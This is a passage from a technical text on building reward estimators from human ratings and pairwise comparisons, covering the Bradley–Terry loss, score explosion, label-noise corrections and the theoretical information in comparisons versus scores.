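Because of the offset, even a clear win doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad. In the worked example, raters strongly preferred both A1 and B1 over their alternatives, although A1 is excellent and B1 is poor. A single comparison also doesn't show how large the difference is. Vote shares partly indicate its size, since a vote of thirteen to one suggests a larger difference than eight to six.

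Ratings can hide small differences in quality. If a rater gives two translations a 4, the slightly better one gets no credit. Such pairs were common among the equally rated answers in HelpSteer2. Averaging over a large panel helps, because some raters will be undecided between a 3 and a 4, and a small improvement will lead a few of them to choose the 4. If one of the sixteen Heidelberg raters moves up a level, the average rises by about 0.06 points on the original scale, whereas the average of three ratings can't change by so little.

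Still, the two kinds of judgement mostly agree. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference between the two helpfulness scores. In 7.4% of cases, however, the scores differed by at least one point but the overall preference was zero, probably because annotators disagreed and their preferences cancelled out.

An estimator that gives each output one number can't represent circular preferences, whichever loss trains it. Preferences are circular when most raters prefer the first output to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Fang and colleagues treat this as a basic limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. No such cycle could appear in the Heidelberg comparisons, because each sentence had only two translations.

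### Building pairs from ratings

A developer with ratings can still use the pairwise loss by turning the ratings into comparisons, with the higher-rated output as the winner. N rated outputs for the same input give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five outputs give ten pairs.

Böhm and colleagues converted ratings into pairs using summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from automatic systems and one written by a person, and five crowd workers rated each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1. The 2,500 average ratings yield up to 5,000 pairs. The same method would turn the 800 Heidelberg ratings into only 400 pairs, because each sentence had two translations.

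They used hard labels, which treat the summary with the higher average as certainly better. Each average comes from five ratings in whole points, so the smallest nonzero difference is 0.2, which one worker can produce by choosing one level higher. A pair separated by 0.2 gets the same label as a pair separated by the full two points. Pairs with equal averages are left out of the loss.

The number of pairs grows faster than the amount of evidence. Each rating enters N − 1 pairs, so with five outputs, one mistaken rating affects four of the ten pairs. The pairs also can't contradict each other. If the first output is rated above the second and the second above the third, the first must be rated above the third. Ten independent yes-or-no judgements could come out in 1,024 ways, but five outputs can be ranked without ties in only 120.

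Fang and colleagues note that statisticians often treat pairs taken from one ranking as independent, even though they know this makes the model slightly wrong. The model can still give useful score estimates, but 5,000 such pairs are less informative than 5,000 separate judgements. A more careful alternative, the Plackett–Luce model, assigns a probability to the whole ranking by treating it as a series of choices, first the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain.

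A large network can also overfit these pairs. Lambert describes how OpenAI dealt with this when training InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human feedback. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 closely related pairs. Shuffling these pairs individually into the training data led to overfitting, so the developers kept all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their loss. Pairs for the same input should also stay together when a developer splits the data into training and test sets, so that the test set doesn't contain outputs the estimator has already seen.

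Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor results when they converted ratings into preferences for pairwise training. They suspected that people have different expectations when they rate answers separately than when they rank them. Asking people to compare answers directly avoids this problem but costs more, since every pair needs a new judgement. Skipping some pairs reduces the cost. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks a coding agent's attempts at the same task, uses a schedule modelled on Swiss chess tournaments. For eight attempts, it needs 20 comparisons instead of the 28 required to compare every pair.

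### Why pairwise scores can grow without limit

With a hard label, a pair's loss is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it. Once the estimator orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further.

Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford on when the Bradley–Terry model has finite best-fitting scores. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that beat an item in the other. An undefeated item violates this condition, and its best-fitting score is infinite. When every input has a single pair with a hard label, every winner is undefeated. A network can't always widen each score gap separately, because all its scores depend on the same parameters,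 but a large network trained on 400 pairs can probably order every pair correctly and then keep widening the gaps.

Soft labels prevent this unless the raters are unanimous. With fourteen raters, the loss for a thirteen-to-one vote is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.56, and training pulls the scores back together if they move further apart.

Larger score gaps don't change how the estimator ranks outputs, but they make its mistakes more confident. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a standard Bradley–Terry model and tested it on a benchmark of answer pairs. When the model scored the wrong answer higher, the gap averaged 3.8 points, which corresponds to 98% confidence. The largest gaps reached 20 points.

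Tan and Monz ran into the problem when they trained ReMedy on pairs built from human ratings of translations. Without any control, the scores rose throughout training to an average of 17.18, with a standard deviation of 5.37. They called this "reward explosion" and added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3:

L(total) = L(pairwise) + 0.1 × the average of [max(r̂ − 3, 0)² + max(−3 − r̂, 0)²]

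A score of 2 adds no penalty, a score of 5 adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and a score of 17 adds 0.1 × 14² = 19.6. Within the allowed range, σ still varies from about 0.05 to 0.95, which is enough to separate good outputs from bad ones.

With the penalty, the average score fell to 1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.50. The share of translation systems that the model ordered correctly rose from 79.6% to 90.9%, while accuracy on individual segments rose only from 52.2% to 54.9%. The gain may have been larger for systems because the penalty removed extreme scores. A system's score is an average over many segments, so a few extreme scores can dominate it.

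The logistic function depends only on the gap between two scores, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Tan and Monz's explanation of the growth, that raising all the scores increases the function's output and so reduces the loss, is therefore only partly right. More likely, training kept widening the gaps while the overall level drifted, since the loss doesn't control the level. The penalty limits both because it applies to each score separately. It doesn't give the scores an absolute meaning, though, because an offset specific to each input adds nothing to the loss or the penalty if the scores stay between −3 and 3.

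A more general remedy is to add a small multiple of the squared scores to the loss, which penalizes large scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* combines this with recentring, which shifts all the scores for a task after each round of fitting so that they don't drift.

### Margins, weights and a regression start

Some comparisons record how strong the preference is, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The standard loss ignores this strength, so researchers have modified the loss to use it. In the table below, d is the preferred output's lead, m is 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one, and p is the soft label, 0.75 for slight and 0.95 for strong. The middle columns show how strongly each loss pushes to widen a lead of one point.

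| Loss | Formula for one pair | Push, slight preference | Push, strong preference | Lead at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 | never |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.50 | 0.88 | never |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.81 | never |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.1 or 2.9 |

The margin loss, which Meta's researchers used for Llama 2, subtracts the strength of the preference from the preferred output's lead inside the logistic function. A strongly preferred output then needs a lead three points larger to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the loss by the strength, so a strong preference counts as if it appeared in the data three times. This makes the estimator learn more from clear differences without requiring a particular lead. Of these methods, only soft labels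 set a finite target for the lead.

A margin can spread scores further apart without improving the ranking. *MathTutorBench* (2025) uses a small reward model to judge mathematics tutors' replies. Adding a margin widened the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies from 2.60 to 7.68, but accuracy went from 0.80 to 0.79. ReMedy sets its margin to the difference between the two human ratings, which restores some of the information lost in turning ratings into pairs. Adding this margin raised accuracy on segments by 0.3 percentage points but lowered accuracy on systems by 1.1.

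Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three modifications are ad hoc, because none comes from a model of how people decide between "slightly better" and "much better", and developers have to choose m or p by hand. They propose learning a set of thresholds along the gap instead. The probability that a rater's label falls between neighbouring thresholds a and b is σ(b − d) − σ(a − d), where d is the gap. For example, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and a gap of 1, the probability is 20% for "no preference", 35% for "slightly better", 27% for "much better", and 18% in total for the two labels that favour the other output. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network, and a penalty on large thresholds keeps them from growing without limit.

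The method also accounts for ties, which fall between the two middle thresholds. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact strength of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results from the older losses, with thresholds fitted to their scores after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. The method improved less consistently at picking the better answer. The version that treats preferences in both directions symmetrically had the highest average score in seven of twelve combinations of training set, base model and benchmark.

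Another way to combine the two approaches is to train on ratings first and then on comparisons. Wang and colleagues fitted a regression model to helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, then continued training it with a pairwise loss. Pairwise training otherwise begins with a high loss, because the network has not yet learned to score answers. After regression, the network can separate good answers from bad ones, and pairwise training can refine its scores using distinctions that the ratings did not capture. With the scaled loss, the resulting model was more accurate than one trained by either method alone.

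But the second, pairwise stage didn't preserve the rating scale. The final model's scores on the benchmark ran from −33.50 to 2.654, although the regression model it started from had predicted values from 0 to 4. The researchers had also exaggerated the effect of the pairwise stage by extrapolating the change in the network's parameters, which may explain part of the spread. Even without that step, nothing in the pairwise loss keeps a perfectly helpful answer at 4. A developer who wants to keep the scale would have to continue training on some ratings alongside the comparisons, or keep the regression model for tasks that need an absolute score.

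## How a few hundred noisy ratings can yield a cleaner reward

A reward estimator can be more accurate than the ratings it is trained on. Every rating contains some error, but an estimator with a few dozen adjustable numbers can't reproduce the separate errors in 800 ratings. Its scores have to suit many similar translations at once, so much of the error cancels out. How much cancels depends on how much the estimator has to learn from the ratings.

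### Pooling the ratings of similar outputs

Suppose 800 translations get one rating each, and the random error in a rating has a variance of 1. Suppose also that the translations fall into 40 equally common types, such as "fluent but missing a clause", and that all translations of a type are equally good. An estimator that recognises the types can predict the average of the 20 ratings for each type. That average has a variance of 1/20, or 0.05, so the estimator's typical error is about 0.22 points, compared with 1 point for a single rating.

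Linear regression does the same without needing separate types. It describes each output by d features, such as its length or the number of untranslated words, and predicts a weighted sum of them. Let Φ be the table of features, with one row for each of the n rated outputs, and let r be the list of ratings. Least squares gives the predictions

r̂ = Hr, where H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ.

Each prediction therefore combines the ratings of many outputs, and outputs with similar features generally count for more. If the rating errors are independent and have variance s², the predictions have covariance s²HHᵀ. This equals s²H, because H is symmetric and HH = H. The diagonal entries of H add up to d, so the average variance of a prediction is

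s²d/n.

This formula covers the rated outputs themselves. For new outputs with normally distributed features, the average is s²d/(n − d − 1), which is nearly the same when d is small but much worse when d is close to n. With n = 800 and s² = 1:

| Features | Variance, rated outputs | Variance, new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 700 | 0.88 | 7.1 |
| 800 | 1.00 | infinite |

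With 800 features, regression can reproduce every rating exactly, including its error, so the estimator is no cleaner than its labels.

Using few features also introduces error, because the estimator misses quality differences that the features don't capture. Suppose the missed differences have a variance of 0.10 with 40 features and 0.03 with 200. If rating noise adds 0.05 and 0.25 respectively on the rated outputs, the total error is 0.15 with 40 features and 0.28 with 200, so the smaller set is better. With 8,000 ratings, the totals would fall to about 0.11 and 0.06, making the larger set better.

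The same reasoning helps explain why it is usually better to spread a fixed number of ratings over many outputs. Quality that the features miss acts like extra noise, with variance u². If each output gets k ratings, the noise in its average rating has variance u² + s²/k, and B ratings in total cover B/k outputs. The variance of a prediction is then (ku² + s²)d/B, which is lowest with one rating per output.

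### Errors that raters share

Pooling, like averaging across raters, removes only errors that differ from one rating to the next. We can write a rating as q + b + ε, where q is the true quality, b is an error that raters share, and ε is random error. Regression averages out ε and learns q + b. If raters score translations with missing clauses half a point too high, the estimator learns to do the same, and more ratings from the same people make it repeat that error more consistently.

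Further ratings from the same people also contain b, so testing the estimator on them won't reveal the problem. A test needs another source of information, such as the reference translations the Heidelberg researchers used to calculate TER.

### Random flips in comparisons

A comparison can't be slightly wrong in the way a rating can. The rater either picks the better output or doesn't, so noise takes the form of flipped choices. Suppose that careful raters would prefer the first output with probability p, and that a fraction e of all choices get flipped at random. The first output then wins if raters prefer it and no flip occurs, or if they prefer the other and a flip occurs:

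p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

A probability of 50% stays at 50%, and as long as e is below one half, the better output still wins more often. The order of each pair survives, but the Bradley–Terry model fits a smaller gap between the scores. With 20% flips:

| True score gap | True preference | Preference after flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
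| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

An output can't win more than 80% of comparisons, however much better it is, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.39. Large gaps therefore shrink more than small ones, which is a problem when comparisons overlap. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. Taken separately, the gaps that best fit the flipped data are 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. But the gap between A and C has to be the sum of the other two, so the estimator can't match all three and has to compromise. This couldn't happen with the Heidelberg pairs, because no translation appeared in more than one of them.

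Flips also make comparisons less informative. When two outputs are nearly equal in quality and 20% of the labels are flipped, the better output's win rate exceeds 50% by only 0.6 times as much as it would without flips. Detecting this smaller margin with the same confidence requires about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²).

Uniform flips are the mild case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, analyse flips whose rate depends on the output. They study binary ratings, but their result applies to any label with two values:

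expected loss on noisy labels = loss on true labels + average of ρ(x) × (loss on the flipped label − loss on the true label),

where ρ(x) is the flip rate for example x. The second term pulls the estimator towards the wrong label, and it pulls hardest where raters make the most mistakes. For a true gap of 2, the fitted gap is 1.68 with 5% flips but only 0.63 with 30%. An estimator would then treat a serious mistranslation as minor just because raters often miss it. If more than half the choices are wrong for some kind of output, for example because raters fall for confident errors, the estimator learns the wrong order.

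### The Heidelberg estimator and its auxiliary data

Kreutzer and colleagues built a translation estimator that learns its own features. It splits the source sentence and the translation into subwords and represents each subword mainly by a vector of 500 numbers. The researchers trained these vectors beforehand on the general translation corpus and kept them fixed. Two recurrent networks, one for each language, process the vectors in both directions. Filters then detect patterns from 2 to 15 subwords long, with 50 filters for each of the 14 lengths. The network keeps each filter's strongest response, which gives 700 features, and the output layer combines them into a score.

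According to the formula for new outputs, 700 features are far too many for 800 rated translations. The Heidelberg labels are fairly clean, because each one averages the scores of sixteen raters. If a single standardised rating has a variance of 1, the noise variance of the average is about 0.045. But fitting 700 features would multiply that by seven, to 0.32, which is more than the 0.28 of variance that comes from quality differences raters agree on. The real network also had to learn its filters from the data.

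The researchers used dropout and auxiliary data to prevent this overfitting. Dropout randomly switched off half of the 700 features at each training step. For the auxiliary data, they took 10,000 German sentences from the general corpus, had the general system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 translations by sentence-level BLEU against the existing references. At each training step, the program drew a small batch from the auxiliary data with probability 0.8 and from the human-rated data with probability 0.2. Each human-rated translation still came up more than 20 times as often as each auxiliary one.

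In terms of the d/n formula, the network can learn general features of good and bad translations, such as garbled words or missing text, from the auxiliary data. The human ratings are then needed only to adjust how much these features matter and to add what BLEU doesn't measure.

The auxiliary data may have suited regression better than pairwise training. In regression, the BLEU scores and the rescaled human ratings both run from 0 to 1. In pairwise training, labels based on BLEU correspond to score gaps of at most 1, and probably much less for nine translations from the same system, whereas a nearly unanimous human vote corresponds to a gap of more than 2. The pairwise estimator therefore had to learn two scales with one output, which could have put it at a disadvantage unrelated to human comparisons.

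Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an estimator trained only on the auxiliary data, so it's unclear how much the 800 human-rated translations contributed to the gain of about one BLEU point in the policy trained on this estimator. An estimator trained without them might have done fairly well, because it would have learned to predict BLEU, and the researchers judged their estimators by TER and their policies by BLEU and similar measures. Kreutzer and colleagues chose the probability of 0.8 because it worked best. If they also tried 1.0, which would have meant using only auxiliary data, the human ratings must have helped, but they don't list the values they tried. Filtering the raters changed the estimator's accuracy slightly, though a different random starting point might have done the same.

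### Frozen language models

A language model already trained on large amounts of text can supply features that a small project could never learn from ratings. The simplest approach is to freeze the model's parameters and train only a small network on its internal representation of each output.

Böhm and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model from 2018, because they considered 2,500 rated summaries too few to adjust BERT itself. They compared it with two weaker encoders, which turned the text into features using pretrained word vectors and layers trained on the ratings. They also calculated the score in two ways, with a general-purpose network and with SimRed, which used only how closely the summary's sentences resembled the article's and how much they repeated each other. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for estimators trained by regression on about 1,600 summaries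 at a time and tested on the rest.

| Source of features | General network | SimRed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Combined word vectors | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Frozen BERT | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The results fit the trade-off between noise and missing features. With weak encoders, the restrictive SimRed design did slightly better, presumably because it left less to learn from the ratings. With BERT, the same design discarded useful information and did much worse than the general network. Frozen BERT with the general network also did better than every automatic metric the researchers tested, even though those metrics could use a reference summary and the estimator couldn't. The best of those metrics reached 0.33.

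Freezing the language model has remained competitive with training all of it, even when the model is much larger. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained pairwise estimators on 1,000 comparisons, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To test an estimator, they had it pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, then scored its picks with a stronger reward model. For chatbot answers, training the whole model gave an average score of 1.49, and training a small network on frozen features gave 1.43. For summaries of Reddit posts, the frozen version did better, at 0.78 compared with 0.69.

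This seems to contradict the d/n formula, because the frozen model describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, four times the number of comparisons. But the formula assumes plain least squares, which uses every feature fully. A penalty on large weights reduces the effective number of features. Direction j in the feature space then counts as

λⱼ / (λⱼ + κ)

of a feature, where λⱼ measures how much the outputs vary in that direction and κ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 10κ for 40 of the 4,096 directions and 0.01κ for the rest. Together they count as only about 77 features. Stopping training early, as Tao and colleagues did, has a similar effect. The estimator can still be accurate if differences in quality show up mainly in the 40 directions where outputs vary most, and a good pretrained model makes that more likely.

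### Synthetic comparisons in embedding space

Tao and colleagues also tried to get more out of the 1,000 comparisons by creating synthetic ones. The usual way to do this is to have a language model write new answers and have another model judge them. Their method, LENS, never writes any text. It works directly on embeddings, the 4,096 numbers with which the frozen model represents an answer:

1. Train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. An extra term in the loss pushes preferred and rejected answers apart.
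2. Add a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keep the most plausible variants, and turn them back into embeddings.
3. Pair variants of preferred answers with variants of rejected ones, and train the estimator on the original and synthetic pairs together.

| Training data | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons, frozen features | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded 2 times with LENS | 1.86 | 1.25 |
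| Expanded 8 times with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| Expanded 8 times with generated text, whole model trained | 1.93 | 1.23 |

The generated-text method did worse even though it had the advantage of a reward model trained on over 100,000 examples to judge its new answers. Creating its data also took 3.6 hours, compared with 0.2 hours for LENS.

The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgements, so the improvement must come from how the estimator uses the old ones. The pairs probably constrain the estimator by giving slightly altered embeddings the same label, which trains it to ignore small, irrelevant variations and so lowers the effective number of features. The type of alteration matters a lot. Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers gave a score of only 1.46 for chatbot answers at eightfold expansion, and sampling from a simple normal distribution lowered the score to 0.94.

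LENS can't replace human judgements, though. Expanding 100 comparisons fourfold with synthetic pairs raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while 1,000 real comparisons gave 1.43 without any synthetic data. The method also copies labelling mistakes, since every synthetic pair inherits the label of the original. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps most of the original quality gap if the noise and the reconstruction error are small, but this offers little protection when the original gap is also small.

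Taken literally, the formula for building pairs combines any preferred embedding with any rejected one, even when the answers respond to different prompts. This treats the preferred answer to one prompt as better than the rejected answer to another, though no rater compared the two. The main scores also come from another reward model, so they don't show directly that people would like the chosen answers more. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on each estimator's choices, but they used GPT-4 rather than people to judge the results. GPT-4 preferred the model based on LENS 61% of the time.

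### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it. Suppose each output is either good (1) or bad (0), that a good output gets the label 0 with probability μ, and that a bad one gets the label 1 with probability ν. The corrected label is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, a label of 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a label of 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Good outputs then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and bad ones average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. Some labels are still wrong, but the errors now cancel on average, so an estimator can remove them by pooling many labels.

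For losses other than squared error, developers correct the loss instead of the label. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for true labels of 1 and 0, an observed label of 1 gets the loss

[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

and an observed 0 gets the same expression with the roles of μ and ν, and of ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, exchanged. On average, this equals the loss on the true labels.

The correction multiplies the variance of the labels by 1/(1 − μ − ν)², which is about 2 in the example but 25 when μ and ν are both 0.4. With the logarithmic loss used for probabilities, the term −μℓ₀ also lowers the loss when the estimator is wrong about the other label, and this reduction grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1. A large network can therefore lower its loss by becoming extremely confident about individual training examples. An alternative, forward correction, keeps the loss the same and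 changes the prediction. It compares the observed label with ν + (1 − μ − ν)P, the probability of seeing a 1 after errors, where P is the predicted probability that the output is good. For comparisons with 20% flips, this would restore the fitted gap of about 1 to its true value of 2.

Someone also has to measure the error rates, usually by having experts check a sample. If the true error rate is 20%, checking 100 bad outputs gives an estimate that is typically off by 4 percentage points.

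If the error rates are the same for every output, the correction subtracts the same constant from every label and divides by the same number, so it doesn't change which output scores higher. That makes the results of a recent experiment with automatic judges puzzling.

### Correcting an automatic judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent that operates desktop software by clicking and typing. Nobody can write a program that checks success for every task, so a vision-language model served as the judge, using the instruction and the final screenshot to classify each attempt as finished or not. The judge accepted some failed attempts and rejected some successful ones. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them, with correct labels, to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system.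 They then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on the remaining tasks and tasks from three existing datasets, applying the correction to the judge's verdicts.

| Reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdict, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdict, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

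The table shows the share of test tasks completed. The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average when each system had its own agent, and 1.6 points when a single agent learned all three systems.

Sumyk and Kosovan attribute the improvement to removing the judge's bias. But within one operating system, their correction shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, so a successful attempt is still better than a failed one by the same relative amount. They acknowledge that such a change shouldn't affect this type of reinforcement learning on average. The benefit may instead come from the size of the training steps, since the correction enlarges the rewards and makes failures negative rather than zero. The improvement could also be due to chance, as they give no error bars. It would have been useful to compare the correction with a simple rescaling of the uncorrected rewards.

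A fixed error rate for the judge is also unlikely to stay correct as the agent improves, because the agent then reaches screens that the judge saw less often during calibration. The researchers suggest measuring the rates separately for different types of task.

### Learning where the labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues go further and estimate a separate pair of error rates for each output. Their method uses a large set of noisy binary ratings and a small set of clean ones. A small network predicts the error rates μ and ν for each noisy example, and the program uses them to calculate a corrected label. It then compares the noisy examples, with their corrected labels, to the clean examples using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Two answers are close when both their embeddings and their labels are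 similar. The network adjusts its error rates to minimize this total distance, so it learns to predict high error rates where noisy labels disagree with clean labels for similar answers. Finally, the reward estimator trains on the noisy data with the corrected loss.

The researchers tested this on three datasets of chatbot answers. They turned the original scores into binary labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the estimator explains. An estimator that always predicts the average gets 0.

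| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Forward correction with separate rates | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates made the biggest difference, which fits the earlier result that uneven errors distort what an estimator learns. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, although several competitors had a lower average absolute error. Language models trained for safety with CleanRM were also safer than those trained with the uncorrected estimator. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, one model's safety score was 0.79 with CleanRM and 0.67 with the uncorrected estimator.

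These results depend on favourable conditions. The corrected loss is unbiased only if the estimated error rates are exactly right, and μ + ν must be below 1 for every output. To prove that the method can find the right rates, Pan and colleagues also assume that every answer has both good and bad clean examples close to it, which is hard to satisfy with a few dozen clean labels. The experiments used artificial noise, with flip rates based on a model's predictions from the text, so another model could learn the pattern fairly easily. Human mistakes may be less predictable. The estimator also started from an existing reward model, so it already reflected human preferences to some extent before training on these labels.

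The main comparison doesn't include an estimator trained on the clean 5% alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels contributed once clean ones were available. The Heidelberg study has a similar gap.

Translation projects would also have to decide what counts as a clean label. If they averaged more ratings from the same kind of rater, CleanRM would treat any mistakes those raters share as correct. Instead, professional translators could check a sample, with enough time to compare every clause with the source.

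## What theory says about ratings versus comparisons

How well an estimator can learn depends partly on how much information each human judgement gives about the outputs. A rating can carry more information than a comparison because it can take several values rather than two. But people may judge the difference between two outputs more accurately than they judge either output alone, and an accurate comparison can be more informative than a noisy rating.

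### The information in one judgement

Suppose two translations of a sentence differ in true quality by a gap g. A rater's score for one translation equals its quality plus a normally distributed error with variance v. The difference between the two ratings averages g and has variance 2v. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a quantity, and for a normally distributed measurement it equals 1 divided by the variance. The two ratings therefore provide Fisher information of 1/(2v) about g.

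A rater who compares the translations perceives the gap with an error of variance w but reports only which translation seems better. The chance of choosing the first is P = Φ(g/√w), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but has normal instead of logistic errors. The information in the choice is

φ(g/√w)² / (w × P(1 − P)),

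where φ is the normal bell curve. When the outputs are equally good, φ is 0.40 and P is one half, which gives about 0.64/w. The comparison is more informative than the two ratings if 0.64/w exceeds 1/(2v), so w has to be below about 1.27v.

If a rater compares two translations by scoring each and subtracting, w is 2v. The comparison then carries only 64% as much information as the two scores would have, because the rater doesn't report the size of the difference. Comparisons can be more informative than scores only if people judge differences more accurately than they would by subtracting two scores.

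Comparisons also become less informative as the gap grows:

| Gap, in standard deviations of the rater's error | Chance of choosing the better output | Information, times 1/w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

When raters are nearly certain to prefer one item, a comparison confirms the order but provides little information about the size of the gap. Ratings stay equally informative as the gap grows, at least until they reach the ends of the scale.

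### Counting by judgement and by minute

The calculation so far is for one comparison against two ratings. The information per judgement from ratings is only 1/(4v), so comparisons are more informative per judgement if w is below about 2.55v. This holds even for a rater who compares two items by privately scoring each and subtracting the scores.

This advantage shrinks when an input has more than two outputs, because each rating helps to measure several gaps. If raters spread n judgements evenly over d outputs, the estimate of any one gap has a variance of 2vd/n from ratings. From comparisons of all pairs, it has a variance of about 1.57w(d − 1)/n when the gaps are small. Comparisons win if

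w < 1.27v × d/(d − 1).

The threshold is 2.55v for two outputs, 1.59v for five, and close to 1.27v for many.

Counting by rater time means dividing the threshold by the number of ratings a person could give in the time one comparison takes. Someone comparing two translations has to read both but reads the source only once. If the comparison takes 1.5 times as long as a rating, the threshold for two outputs is 1.70v.

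Differences in leniency between raters can also favour comparisons. A generous rater adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when the rater compares the outputs. Suppose different people score the two outputs, and leniency accounts for a share f of the rating noise. A rater who compares the outputs by privately scoring both and subtracting then has w = 2v(1 − f), which is below 1.27v once f exceeds 36%. But leniency also cancels when the same person scores both outputs, as every Heidelberg rater did, so comparisons didn't have this advantage there.

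The Heidelberg agreement figures allow a rough estimate of w. About 0.28 of the variance in standardised ratings reflected shared views of quality, so v was about 0.72. If the two translations of a sentence varied independently, their gaps had a variance of about 0.56. Under the normal model, an alpha of 0.24 for comparisons means that two raters' perceptions of the gap correlated at about 0.37, which makes w about 0.96, or 1.3v. At this gap size, one comparison was about 80% as informative as two ratings, so comparisons gave less information per pair but more per judgement. This estimate ignores "no preference" answers. It also depends on how much the translations really differed, and gap variances from 0.4 to 0.7 would put w between 0.95v and 1.7v.

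### Why noise matters more than sample size

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied how accurately ratings and comparisons can recover the qualities of many items. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the analysis and revised some of the experimental figures. Both papers use the normal models above, with a separate quality for each of d items, limited to the range from −B to B. They calculate the minimax error, which is the average squared error of the best possible method in the worst case. With n judgements spread evenly, the error per item is

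- for ratings, v × d/n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × w × d/n and (5/κ²) × w × d/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/√w) × (1 − Φ(2B/√w)).

Both errors are proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of judgements halves both. Which method is better therefore depends only on v, w and B. More data doesn't favour ratings, even though they are the finer measurement.

But these bounds are too loose to show which method is better in a real task. Since κ can't exceed 0.25, v must be more than 80 times w for the bounds to guarantee that comparisons are better, and w must be more than 5,000 times v for them to guarantee that ratings are better. Shah and colleagues leave tighter constants to future work. For small gaps and many judgements, the information calculation gives an error of about 0.79wd/n for comparisons, which again gives the threshold of 1.27v.

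The choice of pairs also affects the error. With the best designs, which include comparing every pair equally often and comparing every other item with one common item, the total squared error over all items grows as d²/n. If raters compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n, because errors accumulate along the chain.

### Measuring the noise in seven tasks

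If people compared items by scoring each one and subtracting, comparisons could never contain more information than ratings, because ratings can be converted into comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to score items or to compare them. They then converted each worker's scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives the 2015 figures, with median times for the whole task.

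| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
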